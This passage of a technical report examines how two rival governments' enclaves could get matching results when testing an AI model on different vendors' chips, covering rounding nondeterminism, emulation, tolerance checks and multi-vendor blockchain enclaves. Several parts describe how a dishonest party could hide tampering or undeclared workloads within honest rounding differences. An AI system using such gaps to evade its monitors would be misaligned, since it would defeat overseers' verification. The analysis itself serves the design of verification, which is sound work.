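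These experiments ran models but did not train them. Training software uses atomic additions in more places, although deterministic alternatives exist and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them.

### How one token redirects an answer

A difference in the seventh digit can change a language model's answer because the program uses the model's numbers to choose each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and under greedy decoding the program always picks the token with the highest score. This should remove all randomness from the answer, but rounding can swap the top two tokens when their scores are almost tied.

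Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two setups reached the same point in an answer. One gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. When each setup chooses its most probable token, the first continues with "know" and the second with "have". That token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the two setups continue from different text.

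The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, they reported that accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. Both figures are standard deviations, so the most extreme setups differed by more.

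The 9 percent amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a test with 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though the wording of more than 90 percent of the answers diverged somewhere. Most of these differences either didn't change the final answer or cancelled out in the total. With FP32, only 2.2 percent of the answers diverged.

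Even 1 point is too much for the match rule as it stands. On 500 questions, a standard deviation of 1.04 points is 5.2 questions. If the laboratory's model were equally sensitive and questions changed independently, going to 1,000 questions would multiply that by $\sqrt{2}$, and taking the difference between two machines would multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$ again:

$5.2 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 10$

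Two honest machines would then typically differ by about 10 questions, and by more than 20 about 5 percent of the time. They would report the same score only about 4 percent of the time, so requiring equal scores would reject nearly every honest result. A multiple-choice test with single-letter answers is much less prone to such mismatches, because only one token can change.

### Measurements across vendors

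Most published measurements compare Nvidia chips with each other, but Fuadi and colleagues compared Nvidia's A100 with AMD's MI210. They ran four models in BF16 on both chips, with the same weights and inputs and one request at a time. Two of the models are dense, so they use all their weights for every token, and the other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some.

| Model | Type | Logits identical in every bit | Answers identical in every token |
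|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | Dense | 9.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| OLMoE | Mixture of experts | 14.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Mixture of experts | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Jais did so well on whole answers mainly because its answers were short, averaging 12.5 tokens, while the other models could write up to 1,024. If two chips produce the same next token with probability $q$, and each token is independent, they produce identical answers of $T$ tokens with probability $q^T$. The chips running OLMoE agreed on 99.85 percent of tokens when given the same preceding text, so the formula predicts that 21 percent of 1,024-token answers would be identical. The actual share was higher, probably because near-ties cluster in certain answers. For a 9,000-token answer, the formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance of a match.

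Rounding can also change which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process a token. In each layer of OLMoE, a component called a router sends the token to eight of 64 small networks, called experts. The router picked the same eight on both chips 99.5 percent of the time in the first layer, but only 82 to 85 percent in the last three. A different pick sends the token through different weights. This matters for the laboratory because, as Cankaya notes, most frontier models are mixture-of-experts models.

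AMD and Nvidia are both American, so these figures are only a rough guide to an American–Chinese pair. Research on Huawei's chips has mostly tested whether training works equally well on them. *MindVL* (2025) compares training software for Ascend with reference code on hundreds of identical inputs and reports average errors within 0.005, which is less than one BF16 step for numbers between 1 and 2. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares the training of one model on Nvidia's Hopper chips and on other accelerators. The average difference in loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, stayed within one-thousandth. These averages don't show how often a near-tie comes out differently on two chips, which is what the match rule depends on.

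Rounding differences between chips can also affect the model that training produces. Fuadi and colleagues trained two small models to imitate a larger one, using the larger model's outputs from the A100 for one and from the MI210 for the other. Everything else was identical, including the random seeds. The two small models gave different answers to 431 multiple-choice questions, or 3.1 percent of the test, yet their overall accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Both scored close to chance, so small differences in training were probably enough to change their answers. Still, if a test program briefly trains the laboratory's model to bring out hidden knowledge, the American and Chinese enclaves would then be examining two slightly different models.

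### Honest results on opposite sides of a pass mark

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when separately written programs compare numbers of limited precision, there is no way to guarantee that they will reach the same decision. The programs may therefore disagree even when all of them are correct.

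The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* describes three programs that process a sensor reading. Each calculates a quantity and compares it with a fixed threshold. Two get a value just below the threshold and the third gets a value just above it, so the third takes a different path through its code. A second threshold then separates the first two in the same way. The three programs give three completely different outputs, all of which may be acceptable. A language model makes the same kind of comparison when it chooses a token or an expert, and it does this thousands of times in a long answer.

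The damage from a disagreement depends on whether the program can recover. If an aircraft's computers disagree about its flight mode because it is close to a threshold altitude, the next few readings will usually bring them back into agreement. A language model does not go back and replace a token, so once two runs produce different tokens, they may never agree again. For systems like this, the chapter finds no practical remedy except switching to a backup or a safe state.

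Rounding the numbers before comparing them can't make them match in every case. Any useful rounding rule has a boundary somewhere, and two nearly equal values can fall on either side of it. If a rule always gave neighbouring whole numbers the same output, 1 and 2 would share an output, 2 and 3 would share it too, and so on, so every number would have the same output and the rule would be useless.

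In the laboratory's test, the boundary is the limit of 200 correct answers. Suppose the chips are honest, but the American one scores the model at 199 and the Chinese one scores it at 201. If each enclave reports only "pass" or "fail", one result would allow the laboratory to sell the model and the other would forbid it. Each government would have some reason to suspect the other of cheating, even though the chips may have disagreed on only two of the 1,000 questions.

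Requiring a second test for any score close to 200 would still leave a cutoff that the two results could fall on either side of. If the band ran from 180 to 220, a score of 181 would require a second test, but a score of 179 would not. A dispute about whether to repeat the test would be much less serious, though, than one about whether the laboratory may sell its model.

The parties can avoid even that dispute, because the impossibility result applies to programs that decide without exchanging their values. If both enclaves publish their scores instead of only a verdict, the parties can apply a single rule to the pair, such as requiring a new test whenever either score is between 180 and 220.

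## How can the results be made comparable, and what does it cost?

If both enclaves publish their scores, the two governments can handle a small disagreement between honest chips. They can also try to prevent it, most reliably by making both chips do the same arithmetic in the same order, but this is slow. Looser methods are faster, but a cheater can imitate any difference the parties agree to ignore.

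### Batch-invariant kernels

An AI service often answers the same question differently because its batch size changes with its workload. In the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the American AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

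A batch-invariant kernel splits each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. In the attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens, the engineers fixed the size of each piece of the sum, so 1,000 earlier tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Matrix multiplication was about 20 percent slower than with Nvidia's library, the figure Cankaya cites. The service as a whole slowed down more, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce a batch of 1,000 short answers, or 62 percent longer, although the engineers had made little effort to optimise it. Cankaya reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its 2026 model, V4.

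These kernels do not make different chips produce the same output. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable inference, reports that outputs matched every time on the same type of Nvidia chip and never between an A100 and an H100. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the machines' operators turned on error correction. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel accelerators but no Chinese ones, and its only guarantee is that batch size and order won't affect the output.

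The laboratory's test doesn't need batch-invariant kernels, because the test program can send its questions in fixed-size batches. They would be more useful for monitoring a live service, but Cankaya suggests recording the batch size at each step instead, which adds less overhead. Ordinary kernels even help with monitoring because their rounding depends on the batch size, so a verifier who reproduces the output exactly can often tell whether the machine was also processing undeclared requests.

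### One order of addition for every chip

To make different chips agree, programmers have to fix the order of every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library that does this. A chip can still calculate many sums in parallel, but it has to add the products within each sum from first to last. RepOps also replaces the vendor's versions of functions such as exponentials. It needs chips that follow the IEEE 754 standard, so it uses FP32, the format in which chips most commonly do.

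On an A100, RepOps made inference 58 percent slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98 percent slower for one with 8 billion. On the older T4, the smaller model ran 218 percent slower. These slowdowns are relative to ordinary FP32, but most models run in BF16 on a GPU's matrix units, which is faster. Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations a second for BF16 in those units and 19.5 trillion for FP32 outside them, a 16-fold difference. Since RepOps nearly doubled the larger model's FP32 running time, a model might run about 30 times slower than usual in the worst case. An 8-minute test would then take four hours, which is too slow for a commercial service but tolerable for a treaty.

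Cooper and colleagues reduced the cost with a system called ReproFuse, which keeps the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 only inside the chip. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier remedy that also calculates in FP32 but leaves the order of addition to the vendor's library. They compared how often an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave different answers to the same problem:

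| Method | Problems with different answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast: FP32, order not fixed | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse: FP32, order fixed in most layers | 0% to 0.08% |

The 0.08 percent was a single problem in which two tokens were exactly tied on the H100. The difference began inside the attention layers, where ReproFuse does not yet fix the order.

More precision alone would have made the remaining mismatches rarer, but no level of precision would have eliminated them. Cooper and colleagues found that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other for about 1 percent of tokens, and within 0.001 for roughly one token in 10,000. Making the rounding errors ten times smaller therefore makes mismatches about ten times rarer.

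Some of the disagreement came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on different days started from different text. This alone made the chips disagree on up to 37.6 percent of problems. Both enclaves in the laboratory's test should use the same fixed date.

Nobody seems to have made a whole language model produce bit-for-bit identical results on accelerators from two vendors in this way. Cooper and colleagues call it an open problem. Fuadi and colleagues provide the best evidence that it is possible. When they bypassed the matrix units, every result of one matrix multiplication was identical on Nvidia and AMD chips. Arun and colleagues have also released a demonstration in which certain Llama models give the same output on a CPU and a GPU. RepOps so far works only on one accelerator at a time, while a frontier model needs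 several.

### Tracing a mismatch to one operation

Once two honest chips are sure to agree exactly, a mismatch proves that at least one of them is wrong, and the parties can find out which. Verde includes a procedure for this, based on a method that cryptographers call refereed delegation. If the American enclave reported 140 and the Chinese one 300, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The enclaves compare hashes of their answers to find the first token on which they differ.
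2. For that token, each enclave lists a hash of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model.
3. The parties find the first operation where the inputs match and the outputs don't.
4. A referee repeats that one operation and sees which enclave got it wrong.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee would use about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The parties could narrow the dispute further, to a single number in the output of a matrix multiplication. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that number might be the sum of 4,096 products. American and Chinese engineers could each check it on a simple computer that both sides had agreed to leave in the guarded room. They would see only 4,096 of the weights, about one in two million.

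This solves much of the problem of blame. A government shows that it is at fault if its enclave does not list its hashes, and it loses the dispute if its enclave lists a false result. However, the procedure can't distinguish a deliberate error from a broken chip, and it never starts if both enclaves are corrupt and report the same false score.

It also works for training, which matters if the test program briefly trains the model to bring out hidden knowledge. The parties first look for the training step at which the machines diverged. If each machine saves 20 checkpoints, then 20 more within the disputed stretch, and so on, it repeats less than 6 percent of the training. RepOps made training the smaller Llama model 67 percent slower on an A100.

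### Whole numbers instead of fractions

Whole numbers avoid the problem of ordering altogether, because adding them in a different order never changes the total. Many companies already compress models to 8-bit integers. Each result in a matrix multiplication is then

$y = s_a s_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k w_k$

where $a_k$ and $w_k$ are whole numbers between −128 and 127, and the scales $s_a$ and $s_w$ convert the sum back to its proper size. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, calculates that no product in the models tested could exceed 16,256. A 32-bit total therefore can't overflow unless it has more than 132,104 terms, far more than these models need.

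The chip rounds again when it multiplies by the scales. Chen avoids this by allowing only scales that are powers of two, such as 1/64. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two moves the binary point without changing the digits, just as multiplying by 100 moves the decimal point, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters.

Chen tested two kernels that normally give different results, on models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model's answers to all eight prompts differed between the kernels with ordinary scales, but matched when the scales were powers of two. Using powers of two changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by −0.28 to +0.48 percent. However, both kernels ran on one Nvidia chip, and other parts of the model still used fractions.

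*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) extends the idea to a complete language model, which produced logits with the same hash on an Arm processor and an AMD x86-64 processor. This is the closest published result to what a two-vendor check needs, because Huawei's Kunpeng processors use the Arm instruction set and Intel's use x86-64. The paper also reports that exact integer matrix multiplication gave identical results on a CPU and a GPU.

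The drawback is that converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly. In the same paper, the original and converted versions chose the same next token in 509 of 512 cases. A laboratory that sells the original could object that the test examined a different model, and one that wanted to cheat could look for a conversion that made the model worse at biology. The test would be fairest when the laboratory also sells the whole-number version.

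### Emulating one chip on another

The Chinese machine can imitate the American chip's arithmetic, so the American chip doesn't have to change. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each rounding step of an Nvidia accelerator. To match an A100's matrix unit, the program cuts off the same digits as the hardware. For exponentials, it looks up the chip's result in a 4-gigabyte table that covers every 32-bit input.

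Cankaya tested the program on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, mostly one layer at a time. On an A100, none of the 71 million intermediate values in an attention layer differed. The other main type of layer matched exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the chips used CUTLASS, an open library of Nvidia kernels. A full pass through all 36 layers on an A100 also matched.

The emulator still gets some short inputs wrong on the H100, because Nvidia's closed library, cuBLAS, sometimes uses a kernel whose order of addition Cankaya has not worked out. With 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the values in one step were wrong. The laboratory's questions are about that short, so the test program should use CUTLASS on an H100. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks.

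Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much computing as an ordinary calculation on the same processor. That is still practical for the laboratory's test. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, or $2 \times 10^{16}$ for 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each. The AMD server processor in Cankaya's calculations could do that in about 20 minutes without emulation, or about three and a half hours with it. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens per question, 100 such processors could finish in the same time.

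*Hawkeye* (2026) also emulates Nvidia's matrix units on a CPU, and Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about an order of magnitude.

With emulation, China would not need a Chinese accelerator, so the parties would no longer have to settle whether one has a proper enclave. A Hygon or Kunpeng processor with an enclave could emulate the Nvidia chip in the American machine, and the two results would have to match in every bit. A hidden function in the Nvidia chip would cause a mismatch, because the emulator would not contain it. An honest mistake in the emulator would cause a false alarm, which is much safer than a false match.

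If the Chinese machine did use its own accelerator, the United States might want to emulate that chip on an American processor. An emulator for Huawei's Ascend or Hygon's DCU would need to know:

- how many products the matrix unit adds at once, in what order, how many digits it keeps and how it rounds
- what the chip returns for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots
- which kernel the vendor's library chooses for each size of matrix, and how that kernel divides the sums
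- where the compiler merges two operations into one, which removes a rounding step
- at which points the software shortens numbers to BF16

Making the results comparable would also require a record of the conditions for each run, including the software versions, the batch size and how the model was divided among chips. The vendor could supply most of this, and engineers could check it by feeding the chip carefully chosen numbers. Cankaya cites studies that have tested Nvidia and AMD matrix units this way, but none that tested a Chinese accelerator. Engineers would have to repeat part of the work on kernels whenever the vendor changed its library.

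### Accepting small differences

A tolerance test allows the chips' results to differ and checks whether the differences look like rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents one for language models. One machine writes an answer. The other reads it and works out which token it would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. This keeps one differing token from causing later ones to differ. Reading is also faster than writing, often by a factor of three to five.

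For each token, the checking machine calculates

$\delta = z(\hat{t}) - z(t^*)$

where $t^*$ is the token in the answer, $\hat{t}$ is the token the checking machine prefers, and $z$ is the score it gives each one. Under greedy decoding, $z$ is simply the logit. If the model chooses tokens at random, both machines add the same random numbers, which they generate from a shared seed. When the machines agree, $\delta$ is zero. It is small for a near-tie and large if the answer contains a token that the model would hardly ever choose.

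The parties average $\delta$ over many tokens and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by running the test on machines they know to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues judged their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. More than 98 percent of tokens matched, and the number of tokens needed to catch a change depended on its size:

| Change to the model or its settings | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
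|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Memory of earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand on matching chips, but unreliable for one model when A100s and H200s both counted as honest |

A second version compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Both versions require the checking machine to have the weights, and each enclave already holds a copy.

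Karvonen and colleagues used only Nvidia chips, and an American and a Chinese accelerator may well differ more than an A100 and an H200 do. The last row suggests that adding a second vendor would let more dishonest changes through, because the threshold would have to allow for more kinds of honest hardware. For one model, they left an honest program out of the main comparison because its differences were as large as those from compressing the memory to 8 bits.

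Cankaya measured which changes the difference between an A100 and an H100 can hide. Switching between two 4-bit formats changed the results 21 to 27 times as much as switching chips did, so a verifier would notice it. Changing the batch size changed the results about as much as switching chips did. A laboratory under continuous monitoring could therefore process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones, and a verifier with the other chip could not tell from the numbers.

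Chen shows that a stricter threshold doesn't always help. He put five kinds of rounding fault into a calculation and checked the results with a tolerance of one BF16 step, the smallest that still allows any honest difference. The check missed four of the five every time, because they never moved a number by more than one step. Mixing up the inputs moved numbers by tens of thousands of steps. So a tolerance test is good at detecting the wrong weights or the wrong inputs, but it can't detect a chip whose errors stay within the range of honest rounding.

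Near-ties between tokens matter more when the answers are long. If 2 percent of 100,000 tokens could go either way, a corrupt chip could hide about 2,000 bits in its choices. The air gap would keep that message in the room, but the chip could also use its choices to steer a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer. A 9,000-token chain would give it about 180 near-ties to exploit. To guard against this, each enclave should write its own full set of answers and check the other's. Steering by the American chip would then lower only the American score, and the gap between the two scores could expose it.

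For routine monitoring, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms in 10,000 comparisons. Averaging over more tokens would lower the rate, but it would require checking less often or spending more on each check.

### Comparing only the scores

The cheapest remedy is to ignore everything except the final score. Suppose honest American and Chinese chips can disagree on up to 1 percent of the questions, or 10 of the 1,000. If one chip reports a score, the other could honestly report anything up to 10 higher or lower. The limit is 200 correct answers, or 20 percent, so the scores fall into three groups:

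| Reported score | What the other chip could honestly report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 189 or less | 199 or less | The model is below the limit |
| 190 to 209 | A score on either side of the limit | The test can't settle the matter |
| 210 or more | 200 or more | The model has reached the limit |

Scores from 19 percent to just under 21 percent are therefore inconclusive. A sensible rule would clear the model only if both scores are 189 or less, ban it only if both are 210 or more, and otherwise repeat the test with new questions. If the scores were more than 10 apart, the parties would investigate.

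Under this rule, an American agency that controlled only the American enclave could not get a dangerous model approved. The Chinese enclave would still have to report 189 or less, and an untampered American enclave would then have reported at most 199. The tolerance is more useful to a saboteur. If a model truly scored 185, a Chinese agency could make its enclave report 195, force a new test and blame rounding. It couldn't do this to a model that scored 140, because the gap would be too large to blame on rounding.

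The parties would learn more by comparing the answers to each question inside the guarded room. Ten honest disagreements should mostly cancel out. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the American score relative to the Chinese one, all ten will shift it in the same direction only about once in 500 tests, so a gap of ten questions would be suspicious even though the rule allows it.

A longer test would narrow the inconclusive range for the same reason. With 10,000 questions, honestly run chips might disagree on 100, but their scores would rarely differ by more than 30 answers, so the range would shrink to about 19.7 to 20.3 percent. This assumes that neither chip's rounding consistently favours right or wrong answers, which the parties should check beforehand on undisputed models.

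Repeating the shorter test won't always help. If the model's chance of answering a random question correctly were exactly 20 percent, its score on a new set of 1,000 questions would be inconclusive again 57 percent of the time. The random choice of questions typically changes the score by about 13 correct answers, more than the chips do. For a model this close to the limit, the parties need either a longer test or a rule that an inconclusive result counts against the laboratory.

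An allowance of 1 percent suits multiple-choice questions with short answers. Reasoning models would need a wider allowance, because two machines that both run the check correctly might differ by about 20 questions. Any score from 180 to 219 would then be inconclusive.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Extra computing | Evidence across different hardware | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
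| Batch-invariant kernels | About 20% for matrix multiplication, 62% for one whole service | None, as different chips still disagree | Nothing, if the chips are of the same type |
| Fixed order in FP32 | 58% to 98% over ordinary FP32 on an A100, and much more over BF16 | One multiplication on Nvidia and AMD chips | Nothing |
| Whole numbers | Depends on the chip | A language model on Arm and x86-64 processors | Nothing in the arithmetic, but the conversion could alter the model |
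| Emulation | At least tenfold | Four Nvidia chips, emulated on a CPU | Nothing |
| Token tolerance | One reading pass per answer | Nvidia chips only | Its choice at every near-tie |
| Score comparison | None | Works with any chips | A change of up to 10 questions in 1,000 |

For the laboratory's test, emulation looks like the best of the exact remedies. It leaves the model and the American machine unchanged, and a few processors could do the work in an afternoon. Until someone extends the emulator to frontier models, the parties could compare scores. Comparing scores would be enough for a model that scored 140, and they could reserve the exact methods for models close to the limit.

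### The whole bill

The duplicate machine is one of the smaller costs. Eight H100s at $30,000 each cost $240,000. If the Chinese machine cost twice as much, the accelerators for both would total $720,000, and the parties might have to destroy some of them afterwards. Inspecting spare chips for tampering would cost about $3 million.

The slower machine determines how long the test takes. If the Chinese machine ran at a third of the American one's speed, the four-hour test in fixed-order FP32 would take 12 hours. The guards would work a longer shift, but the delay would hardly affect the laboratory. For tests in which a model works for hours on each task, however, a threefold slowdown could add days or weeks.

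The software would probably cost more than the machines. Engineers have to write the test program for two sets of chips and libraries, and both governments have to audit both versions. If this took 20 engineers six months, at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $3 million. Much of the work would carry over to later tests.

Exact replay would also need upkeep. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that it depends on every library, compiler and kernel, so any update can break it. The parties would have to freeze the software or keep validating it indefinitely. Cankaya replied that inference is already repeatable under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training is harder.

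Freezing the software also leaves newly discovered security flaws unfixed. For a single test, the parties can agree on the latest versions, validate them, and freeze them only until the test ends. A permanent monitoring system would have to repeat the validation after every important update.

Sampling can cut the amount of computing, especially with an exact remedy. The American enclave could answer all 1,000 questions and publish a hash of each answer. A joint coin flip would then choose 300 for the Chinese machine to repeat. To bring a true score of 200 down to 189, a cheat would have to falsify at least 11 answers, and the chance that the sample contained at least one of them is

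$1 - \dfrac{\binom{989}{300}}{\binom{1000}{300}} \approx 98\%$

With emulation, a single false answer would prove that something was wrong. If honest chips could disagree on 1 percent of the questions, the sample would contain about three honest disagreements, and three more from a cheat would be easy to miss. An exact method therefore needs far fewer questions, though each one takes more computation.

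The saving is much larger for continuous monitoring. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, which rules out repeating everything on a second vendor's chips. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen exchanges a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about 30 server processors after allowing for a tenfold emulation overhead. Checking ten times as many exchanges, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 2,750 processors. That is one for every 73 accelerators in a data centre with 200,000, and the number of processors needed doesn't rise if the data centre grows.

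## What have blockchain projects with several enclave vendors shown?

A public blockchain such as Ethereum is slow because thousands of machines repeat every transaction. A rollup reduces this work by processing transactions on its own machines and posting a hash of the new account balances to Ethereum, where users have deposited their money. Before Ethereum pays anyone out, it needs evidence that the balances are right. Some rollups allow time for objections, so users wait up to a week. Others supply a zero-knowledge proof, which costs about $39 to check on Ethereum, according to *TEEROLLUP* (Wen, Feng and colleagues, 2024). With an enclave, Ethereum only has to check a signature. According to an early explainer by Taiko, a rollup that uses both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, an enclave produces its proof in seconds on one computer, while a zero-knowledge proof may take many computers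 many minutes.

Results from these programs are also easy to compare. The programs use whole numbers, so nothing is rounded, and designers keep out clocks and random numbers. Any two chips that run the program correctly get the same hash if they start from the same balances and process the same transactions in the same order. The operator supplies the balances involved, with cryptographic proofs that they belong to the agreed starting point, so the chips don't need a copy of the whole blockchain. The comparator is a smart contract, a public program that every Ethereum machine runs, so no single party has custody of it.

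### Three arrangements

Developers use terms such as "multi-TEE" and "multi-prover" for designs that offer very different protection:

| Arrangement | What a forger has to break |
|---|---|
| The network accepts a result from any one of several vendors' enclaves | One vendor, whichever is weakest |
| An enclave and a zero-knowledge proof have to agree | One vendor and the proof system |
| Enclaves from several vendors each run the program and have to report the same result | Every vendor whose agreement the rule requires |

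Only the last arrangement is a match rule. If three vendors each have an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, a forger has about a 14 percent chance of succeeding under the first arrangement, where breaking any one vendor is enough, and about a 0.01 percent chance under the last, where all three must be broken. Adding vendors to the first arrangement therefore makes it weaker than relying on a single vendor.

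### Intel and Hygon enclaves signing the same result

TeeRollup, a design by Wen and colleagues, comes closest to an American–Chinese enclave check, although it processes payments rather than running AI models. Each operator runs a machine with one kind of enclave. In its threat model, any operator may be dishonest, and attackers may have compromised up to $f$ of the $n$ enclaves and taken their signing keys.

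One machine processes a batch of transactions and sends the batch and the resulting balances to the others. A smart contract accepts the result once $f + 1$ enclaves have signed it, so at least one signature comes from a sound enclave. The security proof holds only if sound enclaves execute the transactions themselves before signing.

Each enclave generates a key pair and sends the public key to a second contract with an attestation. If the attestation is valid, the contract adds the key to a list, and from then on a signature from that key is enough. The enclaves therefore don't need to check each other's attestations, so an Intel enclave never has to interpret a Hygon report. The laboratory and China could use a similar list, signed by both governments after each had checked both machines. But an attacker who extracted a key after registration could keep using it, so the list should expire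 when the test ends.

A dishonest operator can also switch its enclave off. If too many operators do, users can post their transactions on Ethereum, which starts a timer of several hours. If the enclaves don't respond in time, the contract freezes the rollup and lets everyone withdraw their money.

Repeating a small job in several enclaves costs little. With ten machines, posting the result of 2,000 transactions to Ethereum cost $10.16, or about half a cent per transaction. Wen and colleagues report a fee of 0.6 cents per transaction, 86 percent less than on StarkNet, a rollup that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Five machines on a local network handled about 28,000 transactions a second. With 20 machines on a slower network, running inside enclaves cut throughput by 16 percent and increased delays by 20 percent.

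The paper's introduction lists AMD SEV, Intel SGX and Intel TDX as the enclaves tested, but its description of the experiment has Hygon CSV in place of AMD SEV. The second list is probably right, because the description includes the exact Hygon processor, a C86-3G 7390. That chip appears to predate CSV3. All the machines were rented from Alibaba Cloud, so one Chinese company had custody of both the American and the Chinese chips.

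### Counting machines or counting vendors

TeeRollup's threshold counts signatures from machines, regardless of vendor, so it protects against a broken vendor only if it requires more signatures than that vendor has machines. The largest test had 20 machines, with 12 from Intel (four SGX and eight TDX) and eight from Hygon (all CSV). If the operators expected up to six broken enclaves, they would require seven signatures. Either vendor's machines could then approve a false result without the other's.

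To prevent this, the threshold has to exceed the number of machines from any one vendor:

$f + 1 > \max_v n_v$

where $n_v$ is the number of machines from vendor $v$. Here that means 13 signatures. Any 13 of the 20 machines include at least one from Hygon and at least five from Intel, so neither vendor can forge a result alone. Either can also block one by withholding its signatures, just as under the match rule. A rule that directly required one signature from each vendor would be simpler and would not depend on how many machines each side brought.

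### Is breaking every vendor "nearly impossible"?

Wen and colleagues call it "nearly impossible" to compromise all the enclaves. They argue that the platforms have different hardware and software, and that manufacturers fix flaws promptly.

The first argument holds for attacks that depend on one company's design, such as Mior on AMD. But TEE.fail broke enclaves from both Intel and AMD, and it would have compromised all 12 Intel machines in the 20-machine test.

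The second argument fails for physical attacks, which neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix in existing chips. This makes it much easier to break several vendors at once, because an attacker doesn't have to break them on the same day or by the same method. An attacker who found a flaw in Intel's chip would have years to find one in Hygon's while the hardware stayed in use, rather than the month they would have if Intel fixed the flaw that quickly.

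As with Signal's three enclaves, the argument from prompt repairs is also weaker against a government that can put pressure on a vendor.

### One run, three signatures

*Proof of Trusted Execution* (Habib, Mazzeo et al., 2025) proposes a blockchain that accepts a block of transactions only after enclaves from at least three vendors have attested to it. The design is for Trillion, a planned cryptocurrency exchange that needs faster confirmation than existing blockchains offer.

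For each block, a public random number determines a vendor and then one of that vendor's enclaves, called the proposer. The proposer executes the transactions and signs the result. Enclaves from other vendors check that the proposer's attestation is valid and shows the approved program, and that the hash and signature match the block. Then they add their own attestations.

In the paper's step-by-step protocol, those enclaves repeat only the final verification and do not execute the transactions again. One passage suggests that every enclave re-executes them, but Habib and colleagues present avoiding re-execution as a main advantage, because checking a large block then takes hardly longer than checking a small one.

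This undermines the protection that using several vendors should provide. Suppose an attacker has extracted the signing key of an AMD enclave. The attacker can wait for that enclave's turn and sign a block with false balances. The Intel and Amazon enclaves find a valid attestation, the right program and a matching hash, so they endorse it. The three signatures give little more protection than the table's first arrangement, because an attacker needs to break only one vendor's enclave.

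The paper also states its assumptions inconsistently. According to a comparison table, the system needs only one uncompromised vendor, but the threat model requires that fewer than $k$ vendors be compromised, where $k$ is the number that have to sign. With four vendors and $k = 3$, three compromised vendors could approve a false block even if the fourth was uncompromised. One uncompromised vendor is enough only if all of them have to sign. Both versions also assume that an uncompromised enclave won't sign a false result, but it can't detect one without executing the transactions. Under the current protocol, every vendor that can supply a proposer has to be uncompromised.

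The experiment ran on three Azure machines in one part of Microsoft's West Europe region, in the Netherlands. One used AMD SEV, one used Intel TDX, and the third imitated Arm's CCA enclave in software, with a software model signing its attestations. Blocks took 50 to 60 milliseconds to commit in a small network and just under 150 in one with 225 validators, compared with 380 to 450 for unmodified Ethereum software. Timing started when a machine first saw the block, so it excluded the proposer's work. Since the rule requires three vendors and one of the three had no real enclave, these figures are evidence of the design's speed but not of its security.

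With this kind of endorsement, the Chinese enclave would only check the American one's attestation. China could make the same check on a laptop, and a forged American report would pass on either machine. Two rival states might still find it tempting, because the Chinese enclave would not need a fast accelerator and the laboratory would not have to give it the weights.

Habib and colleagues name Intel, AMD, Amazon and Arm as vendors, so a quorum of three could be entirely American, as Signal's was. A treaty's quorum should count governments rather than companies.

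### What working rollups accept

None of the main rollup systems in use requires enclaves from two vendors to agree:

| System | What it accepts in 2026 | Enclave vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Taiko | Two proofs, at least one of them zero-knowledge | Intel |
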